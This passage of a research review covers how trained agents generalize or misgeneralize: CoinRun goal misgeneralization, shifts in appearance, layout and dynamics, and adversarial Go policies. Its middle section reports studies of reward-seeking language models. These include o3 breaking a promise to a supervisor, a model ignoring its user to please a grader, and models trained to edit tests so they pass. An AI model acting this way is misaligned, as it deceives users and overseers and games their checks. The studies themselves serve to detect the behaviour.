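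An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so the success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers looked at the trained agent's behaviour, they found that it wasn't seeking the coin and continued to the right after missing it.

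Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent failed in capability if it died or got stuck, and failed in its goal if it reached the end but missed the coin. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

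"Go right" is also only a summary of what the agent does, and we can't assume that an agent has a single goal stored inside it. This agent's policy and value estimate didn't match. The value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. Yet when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although its value estimate was higher beside the wall than beyond it.

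### Which kind of variety helps?

The agents had trained on 100,000 different levels, so a lack of variety in general was not the problem. The levels varied in their pits, platforms and enemies, but never in the one respect that would have distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Consider four levels and two policies that are both skilled enough to survive:

| Level | Position of the coin | Reward for "reach the coin" | Reward for "go right" |
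|---|---|---|---|
| Pits | Right end | 10 | 10 |
| Saws | Right end | 10 | 10 |
| Enemies | Right end | 10 | 10 |
| Ledge | On a ledge near the start | 10 | **0** |

On the first three levels, both policies average 10, and adding another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not change that. The reward does not favour either policy, so which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent signs of progress. Moving right gives more frequent signs of progress because the agent can do it at almost any time, but can collect the coin only once.

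Adding the fourth level lowers the average for "go right" to 7.5 points, but a much smaller share of such levels can be enough to steer agents towards the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably, and a larger share reduced the failures further. With 2% of levels like the fourth, "go right" would still average 9.8 points. But it would earn nothing on those levels and no more than "reach the coin" on the others, which may be why so few are needed. These agents had seen moved coins in training, so this was no longer a test on an unseen kind of level.

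In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the training levels differently, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. During training, going right still brought the agent close to the coin, but the agent often had to look for the coin to finish. The new positions were well outside the training range, so the agent had extrapolated its goal correctly.

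The maze agent needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner and enlarged it in steps. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents can keep relying on an imperfect cue if it still works often enough, and these went on using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

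A wrong goal can also survive training because pursuing it helps the agent earn reward. In another game, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half the keys. It occasionally tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

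A designer can't always tell which stand-ins for the intended goal to separate from it during training. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape, which the agent could not have learned from the training mazes.

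*CoinRun* describes another way to settle such questions. Its ACE agent trained as usual, then continued learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward information there. It learned to go for the coin. Someone still has to supply levels where the coin is not at the end, but nobody has to score the agent's behaviour in them.

Varying the layout during training can therefore give an agent robust skills without teaching it the intended goal. Its failures then come from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from lacking skill. To correct the goal, training also has to include cases where pursuing the stand-in earns a different reward from pursuing the intended goal.

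### A stand-in that earns reward everywhere

Unlike a CoinRun network, a language model may know that an automatic grader will score its work. It could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, regardless of what the user or developer wants. Because this policy pursues reward itself, it would earn 10 on all four levels in the table above, and adding more levels couldn't penalise it.

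Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It doesn't fit Langosco's definition neatly, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences still gets a high reward. It becomes a problem when the grader is mistaken or absent. In one transcript that the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model disregarded the user.

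Most of the time, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about the preferences of the grader and of another party, such as users or the company's leadership.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one option and the other party prefers the opposite.
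3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

To reveal reward-seeking, the documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. If they had described only the grader's preference for a certain coding style, a helpful model might have concluded that users liked that style too. The researchers put the preferences in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test.

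They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its work without breaking the promise. The percentages below show how often it broke the promise after reading about a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

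| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. The large change came from the model learning that the grader valued honesty, which suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

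Across 14 coding tests, the late version also followed the grader more often than the early one on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. A change specific to the grader seems a more likely explanation than a general improvement in absorbing documents, because the difference between the copies changed little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership.

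The researchers also tried the method on models whose tendencies they had some reason to expect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method is still delicate, since the documents and training needed many adjustments before it gave reliable results. The tasks were also mostly short.

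The o3 evidence comes from a single run. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The method may not have worked on the new model, or the effect may depend on how developers train a model, which would be good news.

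### Does more variety favour reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run and did not vary the range of environments. They argue that following the grader scores well almost everywhere, so more reinforcement learning should make a model more likely to discover that strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

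As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a model succeeds in all 10,000 of its training attempts. In 99% of them it uses a method that works only in the current environment, and in the other 1% it works out what the grader rewards.

| Number of environments | Practice with each local method | Practice with reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 attempts | 100 attempts |
| 100 | 99 attempts | 100 attempts |
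| 1,000 | about 10 attempts | 100 attempts |

Spreading the same amount of training over more environments leaves less practice for each local method, while practice with the general strategy of seeking reward adds up across all of them. If the model initially sought reward in only 0.1% of attempts, this strategy would overtake the local methods at about 1,000 environments instead of 100. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in its own toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

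The example assumes that the model already seeks reward occasionally, that practising this in one environment helps in the others, that local methods don't transfer, and that reward-seeking works in every environment. If local methods do transfer well, as searching did between SearchQA and WebShop, variety gives reward-seeking less of an advantage.

So far, experiments best support the general account of how traits spread. Van der Weij and colleagues verified their decomposition of changes in a trait on several models and training set-ups, but this doesn't by itself establish that variety will make a particular model seek reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied a related question using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that links the change in a trait to how closely the trait goes with success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, a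 trait that had no effect on reward became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it accompanied bad ones. If no action displayed the trait, training could not produce it.

Reading the instructions carefully and doing what the user wants is as general a strategy as reward-seeking, so varied training should favour it too. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, both strategies earn the same reward and training favours neither. If the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, reward-seeking earns more. Adding many environments with unreliable graders may therefore make reward-seeking more likely, even while it removes simpler stand-in goals such as "go right".

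## Which kinds of change still defeat trained agents?

Each of the six kinds of change has defeated some trained agent, but they don't affect the three families equally. A network trained from scratch can handle a new maze if it has practised in thousands of others, but it can still lose to an opponent that plays strangely. A language-model agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game but still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

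### Appearance

New colours can severely impair an agent that learned from images, as Wibowo and colleagues found in the robot-hand results. There is less evidence on meta-trained agents. Wang and colleagues' agent coped with new photographs, but AdA was tested only with the colours and shapes used in its training tasks.

Language models that accept images have trained on a much wider range of pictures, so recolouring alone should matter less to them. They have more trouble with fine detail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

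The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the questions come in groups of four similar ones, and answering all four correctly four times each takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models would do this an estimated 86% of the time on average.

About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in the image (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). These figures are approximate because another AI model assigned the causes, but a second one gave almost the same share for perception. More reasoning hardly helped on vision tasks. Lowering the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon cut its score for consistent answers from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Reasoning probably can't recover a detail that a model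 missed in the image.

Four people answered one question from each group and got 90.8% right, so the best models were more accurate on a single try than a typical person. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, while the models did the reverse.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three of the four people got right. The 73% therefore describes errors on this test, not how often perception fails in ordinary use. Each question also allows only one attempt, whereas an agent can often look again.

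Two other tests also found weaknesses in visual perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something that the image implied but did not show. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16% of the 2,876 questions were never answered correctly by any of the eight models in three runs. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, so the share of unsolved questions may now be smaller. Neither test measures how much performance drops when a task's appearance changes, but an agent that misreads images will struggle in any environment where it relies on vision.

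### Layout

Trained agents handle new layouts better than other kinds of change. In CoinRun, networks trained from scratch on thousands of levels did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels, although Keshari's agents still failed at ProcGen's Heist. AdA adapted to new landscapes, and the best language models complete almost all the hidden levels of ARC-AGI-3.

A program written by a language model may fail in new layouts that the model itself can handle. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read a simulator's source code and write a program to act in it. One program always succeeded at avoiding moving obstacles in an 8 × 8 grid, but succeeded 84% of the time in a 16 × 16 grid and only 15% and 19% of the time in two smaller grids with randomised layouts. When the coding agent could revise the program once, using the new grid's source code but without any practice, the revised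 programs succeeded every time. The original program had built-in assumptions about its first grid, as a trained network can, but the language model could find and change them.

### Dynamics

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a single driving policy copes with unfamiliar cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked the game's cars, about 500 in all, by how unusual their mass, size, wheels, engine type and other features were. They then trained the policy on the 400 most ordinary cars and tested it on the other 100.

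Their method, SPARC, trains two policies at once. The expert receives the car's specifications, c, and a network ψ turns them into a short code. The adapter doesn't receive the specifications. Its own network, φ, looks at the last 50 observations and actions, h, and learns to produce the same code by minimising

(ψ(c) − φ(h))².

If a car turns less sharply than expected, for example, the adapter can use the recent record of its motion to steer harder. Only the adapter drives in the test. SPARC trains from scratch on one domain, but like a meta-trained agent, it adapts by using its memory while its weights stay fixed.

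The table shows the share of unusual cars that SPARC and two policies without memory got round the track. One of those two policies received each car's true specifications. The last column gives SPARC's lap times divided by those of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better. A car that didn't finish counts as a ratio of 2.

| Track | No memory | Told the specifications | SPARC | SPARC's lap times: ordinary → unusual cars |
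|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95.2% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 1.00 → 1.05 |
| Nürburgring | 81.9% | 89.6% | 89.0% | 1.03 → 1.12 |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 85.3% | 100% | 0.94 → 0.96 |

Even the policy without memory completed laps in most of the unusual cars, so much of the transfer probably came from practising with hundreds of cars. SPARC's memory helped most on the Nürburgring, which is 25 kilometres long. The policy that received the specifications was the fastest with ordinary cars on all three tracks, but on two of those tracks it failed with more of the unusual cars than SPARC did. It may not have learned to use specifications unlike those in training, and it couldn't adjust its driving in response to how the car behaved.

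In a more controlled test, the researchers varied one car's power and mass between 75% and 125% of their normal values during training, and between 50% and 150% in the test. SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of the settings outside the training range. After a game update changed the physics, it still finished with more than 95% of the unusual cars. These are strong results for extrapolation, but they come from three training runs per method, and no people drove the same cars for comparison.

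Trained agents usually still perform worse when they have to extrapolate. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recordings of 20 tasks for each of several simulated bodies. In one set of tests, the new target speeds fell in gaps between the training speeds. The cheetah, for example, trained at speeds up to 2 and from 6 to 10, then had to run at speeds between 2 and 6. In another set, the target speed and the length of a body part were both outside the training range, so the agent faced a new goal and new dynamics together.

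The table shows the average returns of the researchers' own method on its first attempt. Each pair compares new tasks from within the training ranges with tasks from outside them.

| Simulated body | Speeds in the gaps | Speeds and lengths beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 706 → 756 | 935 → 866 |
| Finger | 943 → 948 | 972 → 887 |
| Walker | 786 → 773 | 937 → 788 |

Performance fell by at most 2% when agents had to interpolate within their training range, and by 7% to 16% when they had to extrapolate beyond it. The comparison isn't exact, because the extrapolation tests also changed the body, and some speeds may be easier than others. A one-legged hopper did slightly better with masses outside its training range than with masses inside it.

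The method trains an agent to predict several steps ahead in a compressed description of the world. This seems to help with extrapolation, since an older method lost 27% on the walker's tests outside the training range. In most of the experiments, the largest source of prediction error was working out which task the agent was in.

A designer may have only one version of an environment to train in. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, show that known equations of motion can partly make up for this. Suppose a push moves a cart 3 metres, and the equations imply that 0.1 more friction would shorten the distance by 0.2 metres. The method uses the recorded push to create an example with 0.1 more friction, in which the cart moves 2.8 metres. In general, if c₀ is the training context and T gives the next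 state,

next state in context c ≈ recorded next state + (∂T/∂c) × (c − c₀).

The reward gets a similar correction. The resulting error in the estimated values provably grows with the square of the distance from the training context, so doubling the distance can make the error up to four times as large.

In several control tasks, agents trained with these examples did about as well as agents trained in nearby contexts, while ordinary agents often did worse outside the training context. But in a running task, the ordinary agent did best at target speeds above 2.6. The method also needs smooth, predictable dynamics with known derivatives, and the agent has to be told which context it is in.

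Language-model agents can work out new rules in turn-based games, but there is little evidence on how they handle altered physics. Reading the physics code doesn't guarantee fine control. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent wrote programs that averaged 59.9 on a set of simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 80.6 for the best offline reinforcement learning method. The agent could use recordings of earlier play but couldn't practise.

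### Interface

A policy depends on the format of its observations as well as their content. Shifting the field of view by one cell sharply reduced the success of Wibowo and colleagues' DQN agent. *Vintix II*, a meta-trained model, can't use a new format without new input and output networks. Xi and colleagues' language models may also have come to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this dependence by changing how much of a grid their programs could see. On four tasks, the programs succeeded every time with the original view of 7 × 7 cells, but only 0% or 1% of the time with a 5 × 5 view. They did almost as badly with a view of the entire grid, because they misread the new format, although it contained more information. A single revision without practice raised success to at least 98.7% in every case.

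Revision worked less well when the format stayed the same but the view got shorter. In one StarCraft battle, the shorter view cut a program's win rate from 85% to 4%, and the coding agent's revision, made without practice, lowered it to 2%. A network trained by reinforcement learning won 95% of the time with the shorter view, so the battle was still winnable. The original strategy no longer worked, and the coding agent could not practise to find one that did.

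People also have to adjust to new controls, but they usually manage. Dubey and colleagues' players still finished fairly quickly with reversed arrow keys.

### Goal or reward

A network trained from scratch may fail to adapt when its goal changes, as happened when the coin was moved in CoinRun. A meta-trained agent can infer a new goal from its first rewards, but this works best when the goal is similar to those it was trained on.

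On the Meta-World benchmark, the method of Nakhaei and colleagues succeeded in 83.5% of attempts in its ten training environments but only 15.0% in five new ones. After training in 45 environments, it succeeded in 58.7% of attempts there and 24.0% in new ones. More variety helped with unfamiliar tasks, such as handling a different object, but most attempts at them still failed.

A language-model agent has an advantage because people can state the new goal in words. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models work out the goal without being told. But a familiar-looking request can mislead them. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle without noticing that an important detail had changed. When people were asked about an event that never happened, three out of four made a similar mistake and named a real treaty.

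### Other players

Superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that amateurs beat easily. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo but were poor players in general. Most of these attacks lead KataGo into positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, which it misjudges. A researcher on the 2022 paper learned to beat several superhuman programs the same way without a computer's help.

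Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had it practise from handmade examples of the dangerous positions. It then never lost to the original opponent, but further training brought that opponent's win rate back up to 92%. This took only 8% as much computation as the defence.
2. The researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games after using less than 5% as much computation as the defender.
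3. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it to professional strength. It had the same weakness.

The defences helped somewhat. The new attackers usually won less often when the defended program examined more possible moves, and the nine-round defender was harder to beat when it searched deeply. But most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with differences that Tseng and colleagues found subtle, and people could defend against every version about equally well. KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common.

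The transformer failed too, so the convolutional design was not the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because an opponent that shares an agent's blind spots rarely exposes them. Training against a wider range of opponents might help. The MAESTRO method, for example, selects the environment and the opponent together.

Go is a severe test because an attacker can play any number of games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, which nobody can do against a person. The results show that KataGo makes mistakes people easily avoid, but they don't show that people would withstand an opponent trained against them in the same way.

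We know less about the other families of change. Pairs of AdA agents learned to divide up work, but the 2021 XLand agents never learned to lead a follower to the right place without extra training. A StarCraft test changed the number of units but not how cleverly they played. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for eight units against nine couldn't run with different army sizes. After one revision without practice, it won 94% of battles with 10 units against 11, 14% with 5 against 6, and none with 27 against 30.

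### Difficulties that affect every kind of change

Small errors add up over a long task, especially in an unfamiliar environment. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers, but 29.4 points behind when 16 answers in a row had to be correct.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for six methods that learn from recordings of BabyAI. On a task that takes about 5 steps, the best of the six succeeded 98.7% of the time. On tasks that take about 60 and 160 steps, the best results were 70.3% and 45.3%. None of the six succeeded more than 19% of the time at placing one object next to another, which takes only about 12 steps, so length wasn't the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded at least 95% of the time on all four tasks.

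Agents trained from scratch often need rewards for partial progress, so sparse rewards can defeat them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rewards for partial progress and trained the agents again, one method's win rates in two kinds of StarCraft battle fell from 70% and 95% to zero. New programs that the coding agent wrote under the same conditions still won 100% of the first kind and 56% of the second. The coding agent could read in the source code what counted as a win, so it didn't have to discover this by chance.

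Agents usually handle new combinations of familiar parts better than new parts. AdA adapted to new combinations of goals and rules, whereas Nikulin and colleagues' agent did much worse on types of goal left out of its training. But two unfamiliar settings can be harder together than separately. In Gran Turismo, an earlier method similar to SPARC had most trouble when the car was both unusually light and powerful.

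Trained agents can be slow to notice when the rules change during an episode, because most train in environments whose rules stay fixed until the episode ends. In the earlier bandit, where one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, suppose the left arm has paid 18 times in 20 pulls. The odds that it is the better arm are 9¹⁶ to 1. If the arms now swap payout rates, an agent that relies on these odds will need about 20 more pulls, on average, before it tries the other arm.

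An agent that considers only recent events might notice a change sooner. SPARC's memory covers 50 steps, but its tests never changed the car during an episode. TheoryCoder has solved levels of Baba Is You, where the player can change the rules, but these changes follow a fixed logic that the program can learn.

### How the three families compare

No kind of change defeats every agent in all three families. Interface changes come closest, because some agents in each family failed when what they could see or do changed, though the best language models can learn unlabelled controls on ARC-AGI-3. Sparse reward, a moved goal, and new layouts after training on too few levels mainly defeat agents trained from scratch. Entirely new tasks also defeat most meta-trained agents.

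People also fail some of these tests. The players in Dubey and colleagues' study struggled without the usual visual cues, and many ARC-AGI-3 testers probably got stuck or took far more actions than the human baseline.

The ratings below are rough judgements about the best evidence for each family.

| Change | Trained from scratch | Meta-trained or adapting from memory | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
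| Appearance | Partly handled (Wibowo and colleagues) | Partly handled (Wang and colleagues) | Partly handled (Kelly and colleagues) |
| Layout | Largely handled with enough levels (Cobbe and colleagues) | Largely handled (Bauer and colleagues) | Largely handled (ARC Prize) |
| Dynamics | Partly handled (Grooten and colleagues, policy without memory) | Largely handled within the training range, partly beyond it (Nakhaei and colleagues) | Largely handled in turn-based games (ARC Prize), untested with altered physics |
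| Interface | Partly handled (Wibowo and colleagues) | Failing with new formats (Polubarov and colleagues) | Partly handled (Xi and colleagues) |
| Goal or reward | Failing (Langosco and colleagues) | Failing on most new tasks (Nakhaei and colleagues) | Largely handled (ARC Prize) |
| Other players | Failing against trained attackers (Tseng and colleagues) | Partly handled (Stooke and colleagues), untested against trained attackers | Partly handled with new army sizes (Zhang and colleagues), untested against trained attackers |
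| Long tasks | Partly handled (Zhang and colleagues) | Partly handled (Bauer and colleagues) | Largely handled with source code (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Sparse reward | Failing (Zhang and colleagues) | Untested | Largely handled with source code (Zhang and colleagues) |
| New combinations | Untested | Largely handled (Bauer and colleagues) | Largely handled (ARC Prize) |
| Rules that change during an episode | Untested | Untested | Partly handled (Ahmed and colleagues) |
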